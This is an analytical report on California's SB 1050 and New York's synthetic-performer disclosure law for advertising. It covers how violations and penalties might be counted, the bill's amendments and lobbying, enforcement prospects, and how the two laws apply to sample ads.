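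| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum under the UCL | Maximum under the UCL and FAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One for the ad | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| One for each placement | 40 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| One for each placement and each buyer | 2,040 | $5.1 million | $10.2 million |
| One for each viewer | 500,000 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

The closest precedent is an earlier stage of the same real estate case, the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (1979). The trial judge had counted one violation of each law every time the ad appeared in a newspaper. The company could owe at most $40,000, or $5,000 for each of eight appearances. The district attorney argued that the newspaper's circulation could determine the count.

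The appeals court rejected both methods. It noted that a single ad in the *Los Angeles Times*, with a circulation of more than a million, could bring a penalty above $2.5 billion under each law. The Legislature could not reasonably have intended that, and such a penalty would violate due process. The court instead set a minimum of one violation for each publication, and added one for each person who read the ad or responded by buying or inquiring.

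Under that rule, 40 placements produce at least 40 violations. An advertiser could argue that there was only one, because section 17610 refers to creating and publishing "an advertisement", but even the trial judge, whom the appeal court found too lenient, counted each appearance separately. The 2,000 buyers can probably be added to the count, since the company's sales records may show which of them came from the ad.

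The half million viewers are a harder case because the 1979 rule includes people who actually read the ad. At that time a prosecutor would have needed experts to estimate their number, but an online advertising system may record how many people watched a video to the end. The rule's wording would therefore support a count that the court's reasoning about billion-dollar penalties rules out. Opponents of SB 1050 warned the Assembly privacy committee of "uncapped per-impression penalties". The penalties are indeed uncapped, but an impression only means that a system delivered the ad, which is closer to the circulation figure that the court refused to use.

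Judges have avoided this problem in other ways. In the Overstock case, the trial court set penalties by the day, at $3,500 for the earlier period and $2,000 for the later one, according to LexBlog. At those rates, a 30-day skin cream campaign would bring penalties of $60,000 to $105,000. The higher rate exceeds the $2,500 limit in each law, so if the court counted one violation a day, it must have imposed penalties under both.

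The figures in the table are also maximums. A court must impose a penalty for each violation, but there is no minimum. In an earlier case that the 1979 opinion describes, about 3,000 people each paid more than $3,000 to become distributors of cleaning products after hearing false claims. The penalty against the companies was $1 million, or roughly $330 per violation. At that rate, the penalty would be $13,200 for the 40 placements, or about $673,000 if the buyers were counted too.

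Courts set the amount by considering the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how long and how persistently the defendant committed them, whether it acted willfully, and its wealth. In its summary of the Overstock appeal, the law firm Severson & Werson reported that only one factor, the seriousness of the misconduct, favored Overstock, and only slightly. Overstock had exaggerated its discounts, for example by comparing its prices with the highest price it could find elsewhere.

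A missing label on an otherwise honest ad is less serious than a false discount. If a small company forgot the label and added it after the first complaint, a penalty in the thousands of dollars seems more likely than one in the millions. A large company that kept running the ad after a warning from a prosecutor could expect to pay much more.

### Private lawsuits

A private plaintiff can obtain restitution and an injunction, but not these penalties. The UCL's requirement of lost money or property also applies to private suits under the FAL, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535*.

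Lawyers and legislative staff disagree about how often private parties will sue under the bill. The Assembly privacy committee expected that public prosecutors would enforce it "almost exclusively". ArentFox Schiff saw the bill as "opening the door to private litigation", and Jablon and Malouf wrote that it could create "a broader and more familiar enforcement framework for private litigants". TechNet predicted frivolous suits that would hurt small advertisers and local broadcasters most.

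A customer who paid $30 for the skin cream would have to say that she wouldn't have bought it, or would have paid less, if she had known that the woman in the ad was AI-generated. That is plausible if the woman seemed to show what the cream had done for her own skin, but much less so if she only held the jar. The company can also argue that the customer received the cream she paid for, which makes it hard to say how much it should refund.

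One customer's $30 is not worth a lawsuit, but a customer can sue on behalf of other buyers if the case meets the standing rule and the requirements for a class action. If 50,000 people bought the cream after seeing the ad, their lawyers could claim up to $1.5 million in restitution. A company might settle such a case even if it expected to win.

The committee is therefore probably right about most missing labels, where nobody can point to a loss. The law firms' argument is stronger when the synthetic performer appears to offer personal evidence that the product works. But those ads may already be misleading under section 17500, so SB 1050 would often just add a claim to a suit the plaintiff could already bring.

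Actors who lose work to synthetic performers will find it hard to sue under the new law. If a skincare company runs an unlabeled ad with a generated woman, an actress it would once have hired loses money because the company used a generated woman, which is legal, and not because it omitted the label.

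## How the bill changed on its way to signature

Technology companies and film studios asked lawmakers several times to remove private lawsuits from SB 1050, and lawmakers declined each time. Ashby introduced the bill on February 12, 2026, and LegiScan lists four rounds of amendments, on April 23, June 11, August 13 and August 19. The opponents won narrower definitions, looser rules for the label and strong protection for broadcasters and platforms, but they lost on their witnesses' first objection, that an ad should not need a label if it deceives nobody about the product.

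### The February bill and the April amendments

The February version was short and very broad. It would have made it unlawful to "use or cause to be used" an unlabeled synthetic performer in connection with creating or disseminating an ad. It covered any human-like figure or voice made with AI, machine learning or "computational techniques", in any kind of message. The label had to appear close to the performer and stay there long enough for a reasonable consumer to understand that the performer wasn't real.

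Companies that carry ads objected to the word "disseminating." The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, told the Senate privacy committee that a streaming service "cannot possibly police" ads this way, because a good synthetic performer may be hard to tell from a real one. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the cable industry's group, CalBroadband, added that distributors don't control whether an advertiser includes a disclosure when it makes the ad. These were good arguments, because a station that receives a finished ad would have had to guess whether its performers were real or demand a written assurance from every advertiser.

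The April amendments put the duty on those who "create and cause to be published" an ad, and gave media no duty until someone serves them with a court order. The drafters were probably trying to exempt broadcasters and may not have noticed that the new wording, read literally, could also excuse a company that hires an agency to create its ads.

The Motion Picture Association had also asked for text closer to New York's law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's amendments copied almost word for word New York's description of a performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural" performer. Like New York's law, they excluded audio-only ads. They omitted New York's actual knowledge condition, although the association had pointed to it. The April text also added the exemption for translating a human performer, but it kept the phrase "computational techniques" and the requirement to place the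 notice close to the performer.

Four advertising trade groups joined the listed opponents between the April 21 hearing and mid-May: the American Advertising Federation, its Orange County affiliate, the American Association of Advertising Agencies and the Association of National Advertisers. By then, amendments had relieved media companies of most of the burden but left it on the businesses these groups represent, which may be why they joined.

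### The June amendments and the return of audio

On June 8, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent the Assembly a letter about the bill's April text. Lawmakers amended the bill three days later. The changes resolved two of the letter's complaints but worsened the issue behind a third.

In the June text, lawmakers replaced "computational techniques" with generative AI to keep ordinary editing software out of the bill. Even TechNet's proposed definition had kept the old phrase, so the change narrowed this part of the bill further than TechNet's draft would have.

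The amendments also dropped the rules on where the notice must appear and for how long. TechNet had objected to putting "a 55-character text disclosure" on the face of every ad. The longer model sentence in that version, which used the term "synthetic digital performer", did have 55 characters, but the bill already offered the shorter alternative. The new flexibility made it harder for advertisers to know whether they had complied, because a company can easily check whether a notice sits beside the performer. TechNet was soon warning about lawsuits over whether a disclosure was clear enough, a risk that increases when the law is less specific.

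TechNet pointed out that the bill's definition of a synthetic performer included a "voice" even though the bill excluded audio-only ads, and it asked lawmakers to delete "voice". Lawmakers instead removed the inconsistency by extending the bill to cover audio ads.

Tim Friedlander, a voice actor and cofounder of the National Association of Voice Actors, defended that change at a June 23 hearing. A transcript from the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), records him saying that podcast and radio listeners "have no idea" whether a voice is human. He said a national radio network had replaced every voice actor on more than 100 stations with AI-generated voices. He did not name the network or say how many of those voices read ads, and SB 1050 would cover only the ads. He also mentioned companies cloning performers' voices,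 but a recognizable clone is a digital replica, which the bill does not cover.

The California Broadcasters Association replied that local radio sells spots of 15 to 30 seconds and cannot show a notice while the message plays. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor disagreed, saying that campaign ads already end with a hurried "paid for by" line and that "AI generated" takes one second to say. She was right about the time, but those two words at the end of an ad might not be enough, since listeners couldn't tell from them that the performer was the AI-generated part.

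The June text made two smaller changes. It exempted companies that cannot remove an ad, following up on Ashby's April promise to keep working on the problem of broadcasters who can't control content. It also left ads with invented health care providers to SB 1146, the related bill that later failed.

### The August amendments

The August amendments produced the final text. A comparison of the Assembly privacy committee's summary of the June version with the signed law on GovBuddy shows what they did together:

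- They limited the duty to performers who appear "prominently" and defined that word.
- They replaced "human-like" with a requirement that the figure create a "realistic impression" of a human performance.
- They exempted accessibility features.
- They removed "digital" from the longer model sentence.
- They required the notice to disclose that the ad "includes a synthetic performer", where the June text required it to disclose that "the performer is synthetic".
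- They deleted the clause about SB 1146.

The change to what the notice must disclose matters when an ad mixes real and generated people. If the skin cream video shows two women and only one is real, the company can now tell viewers that the ad features a synthetic performer without saying which woman is synthetic.

LegiScan lists amendments to SB 1050 on August 13 and August 19 but not their contents, and the published analyses don't specify which changes were made on which date. The deletion of the SB 1146 clause is the easiest to place. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved amendments to SB 1050 on August 13 and held SB 1146 the same day, which left the clause without a purpose, but lawmakers may not have removed it until August 19.

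The words "prominently" and "realistic" have a more confusing history, because people were already discussing both in June. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of a June 16 hearing, the Motion Picture Association's Melissa Patack asks for clarification of a "new amendment" on prominent performers. TechNet's Robert Boykin complains at the same hearing about the "recent removal" of the word. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes the bill as covering a "realistic impression" of a human performer. The committee's written summary of the June text contains neither term. The parties were most likely working from different drafts, and the printed bill probably didn't reflect the negotiations until August.

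Patack wanted to know whether a stadium full of generated people would count as prominent because it fills the screen, or as incidental if human actors were in the foreground. The August definition partly settles the question, because under it the size of the crowd on screen doesn't matter.

### The case for the bill

Supporters said the bill would protect both consumers and performers. Ashby told the June 23 hearing that the state's creative economy supports more than 750,000 jobs and generates over $190 billion. She said using synthetic performers lets advertisers "avoid the responsibility of hiring real workers". Those figures cover the whole industry, and the number of jobs at risk from generated performers in commercials is surely much smaller. She also said more than three-quarters of American adults want steps to regulate AI-altered content, which is some evidence of public concern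 but doesn't show that people want this label.

SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist, Shane Gusman, said that replacing actors with synthetic performers, "perhaps trained on stolen performances", endangers jobs and devalues human artistry. According to the Assembly privacy committee, the union's latest contract with the film and television studios already bars synthetic performers unless they bring "significant additional value" to a production, and requires producers to notify the union and bargain before using one. SB 1050 does not give actors these protections, but it applies to advertisers who have never signed a union contract.

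TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, said unlabeled synthetic performers lead consumers to believe a real person is endorsing or demonstrating a product. Friedlander said human performers also bring "accountability", and that consumers base purchases on trust in a performance they think is human. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff added that synthetic performers can be flawless in a way that is "impossible in real life". This point is strong for skin cream ads, where perfect skin can suggest a result no cream would produce, but it has little relevance to an ad in which a synthetic voice reads out a mattress discount.

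Bauer-Kahan said she wants to live in a world where people know whether what they see is real, and she put less weight on whether the label would affect purchases. She said her 11-year-old now points out which commercials are AI. She acknowledged that the real person in a commercial is often an actor, but she considered the label useful because it tells viewers that there was no actor at all.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children, also supported the bill. So did the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Teamsters, the Music Artists Coalition and two youth groups, GenUp and the National AI Youth Council.

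Assemblymember Carl DeMaio, a San Diego Republican, wasn't persuaded and asked what harm a fictitious person could do if it impersonated nobody, giving the example of Daffy Duck endorsing a product. Bauer-Kahan pointed out that the bill wouldn't cover Daffy Duck. DeMaio also said that many people who make things with AI don't know every state regulation. He suspected that the bill's real aim was to keep actors employed, and said that if so, supporters should "simply state it as such". Gusman replied that the union was certainly protecting its artists but wouldn't have brought the bill if it didn't benefit consumers.

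### Whether an ad must deceive anyone

The two sides nearly agreed about false testimonials. Gusman asked lawmakers to imagine a generated teenager in an acne cream ad, with before and after pictures showing a miraculous recovery. Patack called this "a great example" and said her association would probably not oppose a bill limited to performers who describe experiences they never had. The two sides disagreed about all other ads, such as one in which a generated woman only smiles and holds up a box of cereal.

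TechNet proposed requiring a label only when the synthetic performer would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about a "material claim or characteristic" of the product. A fact is material if it is likely to influence the decision to buy. TechNet's coalition argued that California has always tied advertising disclosures to a risk of material deception. It also said a label on an incidental or plainly fictional figure gives consumers no useful information, and that people who see such labels everywhere "learn to ignore" the ones that matter. TechNet called this label fatigue and said courts had recognized it, but cited no case or study in its letter.

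TechNet's amendment would have left very little of the bill, because the False Advertising Law already prohibits ads that deceive consumers about a material feature of a product, whether or not they use a synthetic performer. TechNet's claim that its wording "does not weaken the bill's core purpose" is therefore hard to accept.

The opponents were right that the bill's stated purpose doesn't match its scope. The Legislature found the disclosure necessary to prevent deceptive advertising, but the duty applies even if nobody could be misled about the product. Supporters answer that the deception is about the performer. Friedlander said an unlabeled synthetic performer in a commercial is "by its very nature untrue and deceptive".

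Whether that kind of deception matters depends partly on what shoppers care about. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that some consumers may want to consider whether a company hires human actors when they decide what to buy. For those consumers the casting is material, even though it is unrelated to the product itself. TechNet's wording would have excluded this concern because it counted only claims about the goods or services and their characteristics. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about whether an advertiser should have to correct a false belief about who is selling the product, as the union thought, or only false beliefs about the product itself, as TechNet thought.

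The Reason Foundation took a position between them. In its May testimony, it praised the April text as "a careful regulatory approach" that would extend existing law instead of replacing it. It thought the bill identified one type of omission that can mislead, without redefining deception. It proposed limiting the bill to realistic "real customer" ads and professional endorsements, such as an ad with an invented lawyer whose status viewers might rely on. This limit would have been easier to apply than TechNet's test, because an advertiser can tell whether its ad looks like a testimonial by watching it, but may need a survey or a lawsuit to learn whether consumers are likely to be deceived. The April text excluded audio ads, so the foundation's description of the bill as narrow fits the final law less well.

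### What the opponents asked for and what they got

Lawmakers accepted most of the requests about drafting and refused those that would have made the law harder to enforce.

| Request | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| Relieve media of the duty to police ads | Delayed their duty until a court order (April) |
| Leave out routine production software | Limited the bill to generative AI (June) |
| Allow flexibility in the form of the notice | Dropped the placement and duration rules (June) |
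| Exclude audio-only ads | Agreed in April, then reversed in June |
| Cover only "highly-realistic" figures | Adopted "realistic" (August) |
| Exempt accessibility features | Added the exemption (August) |
| Exempt illustrative figures that make no claim | Refused, but limited the duty to prominent performers (August) |
| Require likely deception about something material | Refused |
| Allow 30 days to correct a mistake | Refused |
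| Protect documented good-faith decisions | Refused |
| Cap civil penalties at $25,000 | Refused |
| End private lawsuits | Refused |

TechNet's main argument about enforcement was that businesses would learn whether they had complied only after someone sued them. Gusman responded publicly in general terms, saying that the union had accepted significant amendments and would keep negotiating, but that the bill "needs to work".

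The right to cure would have given a business 30 days after written notice to fix an error before anyone could file a civil case. TechNet's June letter limited this right to inadvertent errors. By August, TechNet was asking for a cure period "before any enforcement action" in its floor alert, a short appeal to legislators before the final vote. That version would have made the law very weak for short campaigns, because a company could run an unlabeled ad for two weeks, receive a notice on the last day and have nothing left to correct.

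The safe harbor was a more reasonable request, because even a careful advertiser could misjudge some of the law's vaguer terms. It would have protected a business that documented a good-faith decision that its ad didn't need a label. But companies might have kept a lawyer's memo on file for every doubtful ad, and a prosecutor would then have had to prove bad faith.

TechNet justified the $25,000 cap by arguing that brands launch several campaigns a day and that automated systems place the ads too widely for a company to stop them all the moment it finds a mistake. At $2,500 per violation, an advertiser would reach the cap after ten. The cap would protect a small firm from ruin, but a large one could treat it as a minor expense. It is about a third of the fee that Kapwing estimated for a single Lil Miquela post.

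The Motion Picture Association wanted the Attorney General and other public prosecutors to enforce the law, while TechNet, in its August alert, wanted the Attorney General alone to do so. Both opposed private suits, which Patack called "an invitation to litigation" against wealthy companies. The Assembly privacy committee expected few such suits. If so, allowing them makes little difference to the union or to advertisers. The opponents kept asking to remove them, so they presumably saw more risk in them than the committee did.

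The advertising trade groups opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and the Motion Picture Association took the position "oppose unless amended". According to MediaPost, the ad industry objected that the law burdens ordinary commercial speech. Better-drafted definitions would not have resolved that objection.

### The votes

No vote on the bill was close, despite this opposition. The Senate passed the April version 38–0 on May 28, after three committees approved it unanimously. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved the June version 13–2, the arts committee 9–0 and the Judiciary Committee 10–1.

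The appropriations committees in both houses placed the bill on the suspense file, where they hold bills with significant costs until deciding which may proceed. The Senate committee warned of "significant to major cost pressure" on the courts if the bill led to many new civil cases, but passed it 7–0. The Assembly committee passed it 12–1 with the August 13 amendments.

The Assembly passed the bill 66–7 on August 31, the final day of the session. TechNet had urged members to vote no unless they amended it further. Later that day, all 40 senators voted to approve the Assembly's changes, which included covering audio ads that the Senate's version had excluded. The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 9, and he signed it a week later.

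## New York's law and its first months

California's drafters borrowed part of their definition from a New York law that is shorter than SB 1050 and passed much faster. The New York Legislature passed the bill, S.8420-A, on June 17, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 11, hours before the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws, and it took effect on June 9, 2026.

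The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) adds the rule to section 396-b of the General Business Law, which since 1965 has required dealers to make clear in their ads that they are dealers. The enacted text is a little over two printed pages long, and many of the open questions about the law come from what it omits.

### What counts as a synthetic performer

Under section 396-b, a synthetic performer is a "digitally created asset" that someone made, copied or altered on a computer with either generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be "intended to create the impression" that it is giving a visual or audiovisual performance of a human performer. The human performer it portrays must not be recognizable as "any identifiable natural performer".

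Almost everything a computer does involves a software algorithm, so that phrase greatly widens the law. A figure that animators built with older computer graphics can count, so a Lil Miquela post could need a label however her owners made it. The law firm McDermott, in *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, agrees that the definition may cover traditional visual effects. Croke Fairchild notes that nobody has tested this, and raises the case of motion capture, where a real actor's movements drive a digital figure. The firm suggests that the actor may still be recognizable, which would take the figure outside the definition. Recognition seems unlikely if the face is invented, since few viewers can identify an actor by movement alone.

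The word "intended" makes the definition depend on the advertiser's aim. An advertiser whose cartoonish spokeswoman fools some viewers can argue that it never meant her to pass for human, while a slightly stylized figure can still meet the definition if the advertiser wanted viewers to think she was real. Advertisers rarely write down that they want to fool people, so a court would have to infer the intention mostly from how lifelike the figure looks.

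Some accounts of the law give a simpler definition. Huamani reported that state law defines synthetic performers as "digitally-created media that appear as a real person", and the law firm Hunton used nearly the same words in *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* (2025). The phrase is a fair summary, but it isn't in the statute, and it omits the intent requirement and the exclusion of recognizable performers.

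The law almost certainly covers photographs, and for an online clothing store this may be the most important thing about it. A performance need only be "visual", and the statute's list of advertising media includes newspapers, magazines and billboards, none of which normally carry video. Croke Fairchild lists AI-generated models in product photography first among the common uses that may need a label.

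The statute doesn't say how prominent a generated performer must be to require a disclosure. Samantha Rothaus, an advertising lawyer at Davis+Gilbert, complained that it doesn't specify whether a partial body shot or a crowd in the background counts. McDermott thinks the word "asset" could cover isolated human features, so a generated hand holding a watch might require a disclosure. A generated crowd in a stadium fits the definition more easily, because the advertiser clearly intends viewers to see people.

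### Who must disclose, and what they must know

The duty applies to a business that "produces or creates" an ad for the property or services it sells. This covers the skincare company from the earlier examples, which sells the advertised cream, but not its advertising agency, which sells advertising. Croke Fairchild also reads the text as placing the main responsibility on the brand, but warns agencies not to rely on this because their contracts may require them to pay anyway.

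A company less clearly "produces or creates" an ad when it hires an agency to make it. In ordinary speech it probably does, much as a film producer produces a film without touching the camera. But the 1965 part of the section covers people who cause an ad to be made "directly or indirectly", and the drafters didn't repeat those words in the new rule just below it. A company could argue from that omission that the new rule doesn't cover ads it hires others to make. Nobody would then owe a disclosure for an ad made by an outside agency. Courts usually avoid readings that defeat most of a law's purpose, so this argument is likely to fail.

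New York's law requires a company to disclose a synthetic performer only if the company "has actual knowledge" that the ad contains one. If an ad agency says a synthetic performer is a real actress and the company believes it, the company has no duty to disclose, even if one phone call would have revealed the truth.

Section 396-b doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as a company's. The bill's first printed version, which the New York State Senate published on June 9, 2025, also applied where an "agent or employee" of the company knew, but lawmakers removed those words. An advertiser could therefore argue that what a junior designer or an outside agency knew is not enough.

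The text weakens that argument. The 1965 language defines "person" to include a firm's agents and employees, and the new rule uses the same word, so the drafters may have been deleting a repetition.

The knowledge condition also gives companies a reason to avoid keeping records. Croke Fairchild admits that thorough records "can supply the very knowledge that triggers the obligation". It still recommends keeping creative briefs, prompts and vendor statements, because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court and a company may need them to show that an exclusion applies.

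### The exclusions

Section 396-b excludes audio ads. Like SB 1050, it also exempts ads that use AI solely to translate a human performer's speech, and ads for films, video games and similar works if the ad uses the synthetic performer the same way the work does.

The translation exclusion covers dubbing a real actress into Spanish. Many translation tools now also redraw the speaker's mouth to match the new words, and Croke Fairchild doubts that this counts as translation, because it changes the actress's visual performance. Even so, the advertiser would usually not have to label the ad, since redrawing her mouth rarely makes an identifiable actress unrecognizable.

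An AI-generated voice over video of a jar is a harder case. The ad is not an audio ad, and McDermott thinks a synthetic voice might be a covered "asset". But the definition requires a visual or audiovisual performance, and an unseen narrator gives only an audible one. According to Croke Fairchild, the sponsor's memorandum described the definition as including "audio" performances, but the enacted text omits that word. The voice alone probably needs no label, though the firm advises advertisers not to assume so.

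The audio exclusion seems to have had an unintended effect. It provides that "this section" does not apply to audio ads, but the section includes the 1965 rule about dealers, which expressly covers radio. Read literally, the exclusion now lets a dealer hide its status in a radio ad without violating section 396-b.

Section 396-b does not apply to "any medium used for advertising" that publishes or disseminates an unlabeled ad, even if the company running it knows the performer is synthetic. The exemption remains even after a notice or court order. A social network that generates an ad for its own subscription service would still have to label it, because it is also the seller.

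### Penalties and missing terms

The civil penalty for leaving out the disclosure is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The statute fixes these amounts, although *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* (Hughes, 2026) reported later fines of "up to" $5,000. A violation "shall result in" the penalty, so a court seems to have no power to lower it for a small business or an honest mistake.

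Section 396-b doesn't define a violation. Suppose the skincare company knowingly runs its unlabeled video in 40 placements and has never violated the law before:

| Method of counting | Penalty |
|---|---:|
| One violation for the ad | $1,000 |
| One for each placement, with the last 39 as later violations | $196,000 |
| One for each placement, all at the first-violation rate | $40,000 |

The $40,000 figure assumes that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after an earlier penalty, which the statute doesn't specify either.

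The wording favors counting the ad as one violation, however often it runs. The duty applies to a company that "produces or creates" an advertisement, and the company creates the video once. The Attorney General could answer that $1,000 is trivial for a national brand and that the Legislature can't have intended such a small penalty for a large campaign.

Penalties can still be large when violations are counted by the ad. If an online store uses generated models in 500 product photos without disclosing it, and each photo is an ad, the store owes $1,000 for one and $5,000 for each of the other 499, or $2,496,000 in all. A store with a large catalog may therefore face a much bigger penalty than a brand with one television commercial that millions of people see.

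The statute doesn't name an enforcer or give consumers an express right to sue. McDermott and Croke Fairchild expect the Attorney General to enforce it. Croke Fairchild points to section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets that office sue businesses over repeated or persistent illegality.

The statute also does not define "conspicuously" or offer model wording. Croke Fairchild and McDermott both suggest borrowing the Federal Trade Commission's standard, under which a disclosure appears near the relevant content, is large enough to notice, and stays up long enough for people to notice it. Croke Fairchild's shortest sample label is "AI-generated performer", which fits almost anywhere, while one of McDermott's is 22 words long, which few people could read during a six-second video.

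The law's geographic reach is also unclear. The 1965 rule applies to ads placed before the public "in this state", but the disclosure rule doesn't contain that phrase. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* concludes that any visual or audiovisual ad distributed to a consumer in New York needs the label. Croke Fairchild considers the question open but advises companies to treat national campaigns as covered. That advice makes sense for a streaming ad that plays in Brooklyn, but whether New York can penalize an Ohio furniture store because someone in Buffalo opened its website is much less clear.

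### How the bill passed

The New York State Senate's page for S.8420 lists a predecessor from the 2023–2024 session. In 2025 the same sponsors, Senator Michael Gianaris and Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal, first pursued another pair of bills, S.1228-C and A.606-B. Most of the industry's public objections concern that earlier pair.

The American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) opposed the earlier bills, as did the national advertisers' and broadcasters' associations. In *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope*, the 4As warned of "compliance uncertainty" and a burden on brands and their agencies. The Business Council, a state business group, also opposed the bills in its memo *S.1228-C (Gianaris) / A.606-B (Rosenthal)*. The warning about uncertainty has held up well, since lawyers still can't interpret much of the enacted text with confidence.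 The burden on agencies may be lighter than the 4As feared if the duty belongs to the brand.

Broadcasters got more of what they wanted. They had objected that the earlier bills would make local stations label any ad with a computer-generated character, and they had campaigned against those bills on radio and television. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Synthetic Performer Bill Amendments Help Broadcasters* describes "a series of negotiations and long nights" that produced the new bill.

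According to Open States (2025), a site that tracks legislation, the Senate received that bill on June 9, amended it on June 10 and passed it on June 13, and the Assembly passed it four days later. Both votes were unanimous, as Regulatory Oversight's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* (2026) reported. The law firm Loeb & Loeb wrote in *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) that a "last-minute amendment" removed audio ads. But the June 9 version already excluded them, so that concession came with the switch to the new bill.

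The June 10 amendment mattered most to media companies because it removed two provisions in the June 9 print. Under the first, a station or website could become liable once it received written notice that an ad contained a synthetic performer. It then had at most five days, or as long as was technically or practically feasible, to stop the ad or add the disclosure. The second penalized media that removed or altered an advertiser's label.

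Several published summaries still describe the old text, according to Croke Fairchild. Any that give New York platforms five days to act are describing a version that lasted one day. The current text also lacks the rule against altering labels, so a website that crops the disclosure out of an ad does not violate section 396-b.

The New York State Broadcasters Association called the result "not perfect" but urged Hochul to sign it. Huamani reported that the association remained concerned about the broad definition. Its president said in June 2026 that local stations were ready to comply.

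SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter. In an August 2025 letter to Hochul, the union argued that purely synthetic performers in ads make "fraud, abuse, and exploitation" possible, and presented the bill as consumer protection. Hochul signed it at the union's New York office, according to the union's account, *These Protections Confront The Very Real And Immediate Risks* (2025). After the law took effect, Rebecca Damon, who leads the union's New York local, also spoke openly about jobs, telling Hughes that the law's protections "mitigate performance replacement".

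Gianaris said the law was also meant to protect performers from having their image and likeness replaced by AI. Like SB 1050, section 396-b can do this only indirectly. A companion law that Hochul signed the same day deals with likenesses directly, but it concerns digital replicas of dead performers.

### Complaints and enforcement since June 2026

Consumers began complaining within about three months. The Attorney General's office told Bloomberg Law that it was already receiving complaints, according to a summary of the Bloomberg Law report in Net Influencer, a trade publication. The summary appeared in September, while SB 1050 was awaiting Newsom's signature. It doesn't give the number of complaints or name any advertiser, so it shows only that some New Yorkers know about the law and complain to the office.

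As of August 31, Croke Fairchild knew of no guidance from the Attorney General and no major lawsuit challenging the law. No penalty or lawsuit under section 396-b appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the Attorney General's office could be investigating privately.

Attorney General Letitia James gave the clearest sign of official interest on November 17, when she announced an AI enforcement unit. Her office cited the synthetic performer law among the laws it can use against harms from AI, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), published by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, which is still hiring.

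Unlabeled ads may not be the first priority of the New York attorney general's new AI unit, because its other work addresses more serious problems. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that, starting January 1, 2027, the unit will lead enforcement of the state's new safety law for developers of advanced AI models. It will also work on privacy, cybersecurity, scams and chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users.

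These cases are also hard to start from a complaint. Viewers can usually only suspect that a face is generated, and they are least likely to suspect the most convincing ones. To prove that the advertiser knew, the office would need the advertiser's records, such as the creative brief or the agency's invoice. If each ad counts as one violation, a case over a single commercial would bring in $1,000. A store with hundreds of unlabeled product photos, or an ad that also makes false claims, would be a more worthwhile first case.

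## Nine advertisements under the California and New York laws

An advertiser with a national campaign has to satisfy both laws, and neither is stricter on every point. This table compares the signed text of SB 1050 from GovBuddy with the enacted New York text from the New York State Senate.

| | California, section 17610 | New York, section 396-b |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Video and audio, probably not still images | Video and still images, not audio |
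| Prominence | Only performers who appear "prominently" | Any performer in the ad |
| Technology | Generative AI, "in whole or in part" | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" |
| Advertiser's knowledge | No stated condition, though courts may require negligence | Actual knowledge |
| Wording of the label | Close to one of two model sentences | Advertiser's choice |
| Media that carry the ad | Must remove it after a court order | No duty |
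| Penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation under each of two laws, and possible criminal charges | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| Private suits | Open to people who lost money or property | No express right |

The nine ads below illustrate these differences. Unless otherwise noted, the company selling the product makes the ad itself, knows how it made the performers, and runs the ad in both states after California's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. No court appears to have ruled on any of these situations, so the answers are based on the wording of the statutes.

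| Ad | Label in California? | Label in New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated spokesperson in a video | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, almost certainly |
| Generated hand wearing a watch in a video | Probably | Probably |
| AI voice in a podcast spot | Yes, almost certainly | No, almost certainly |
| Generated model in a still product photo | Probably not | Yes, very likely |
| Generated crowd behind a real actor | Only if it illustrates or reacts to the message | Probably |
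| Virtual influencer made with conventional computer graphics | No, almost certainly | Probably |
| Real actor dubbed by AI, with redrawn lips | Probably not | Very likely not |
| Film trailer showing the film's AI character | No, almost certainly | No, almost certainly |
| Clone of a real celebrity | No, almost certainly | No, almost certainly |

### Ads that need a label in both states

An AI-generated man stands in a kitchen, switches on a blender and explains why it is quieter than competing blenders. Under California's SB 1050, he creates a "realistic impression" of a human performance, demonstrates the product in the foreground and delivers the commercial message.

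In New York, the outcome depends on the words "intended to create the impression". The law firm Reed Smith, in *Fake performer, real penalty*, advises advertisers to keep records of the creative process, since a brief or prompt that asked for a mannequin or a cartoon could show that nobody meant the figure to pass for human. Here the records would hurt the company, because its prompt asked for a friendly man in his forties.

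The watch ad is a short video of a generated hand turning its wrist to catch the light. The hand probably counts as a "representation" in California and an "asset" in New York, and it is plainly "demonstrating or illustrating the product". Croke Fairchild considers the New York question unresolved and treats a label as cautious rather than clearly required. The best argument against requiring a label is fairly weak. It is that both laws refer to the performance of "a human performer" and a hand isn't a whole performer, but a real hand model also performs with only a hand.

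Suppose the watch company films a real hand model and uses a generative tool to remove a scar. Ordinary retouching of an actress's face stays outside both laws because people can still recognize her, but hardly anyone can recognize a person from a hand. Read literally, California's definition might include the edited hand, since the company made it "in part" with generative AI, it looks real and it matches no identifiable person. New York's definition includes assets that a company merely "modified" with a software algorithm, so it might even cover color correction.

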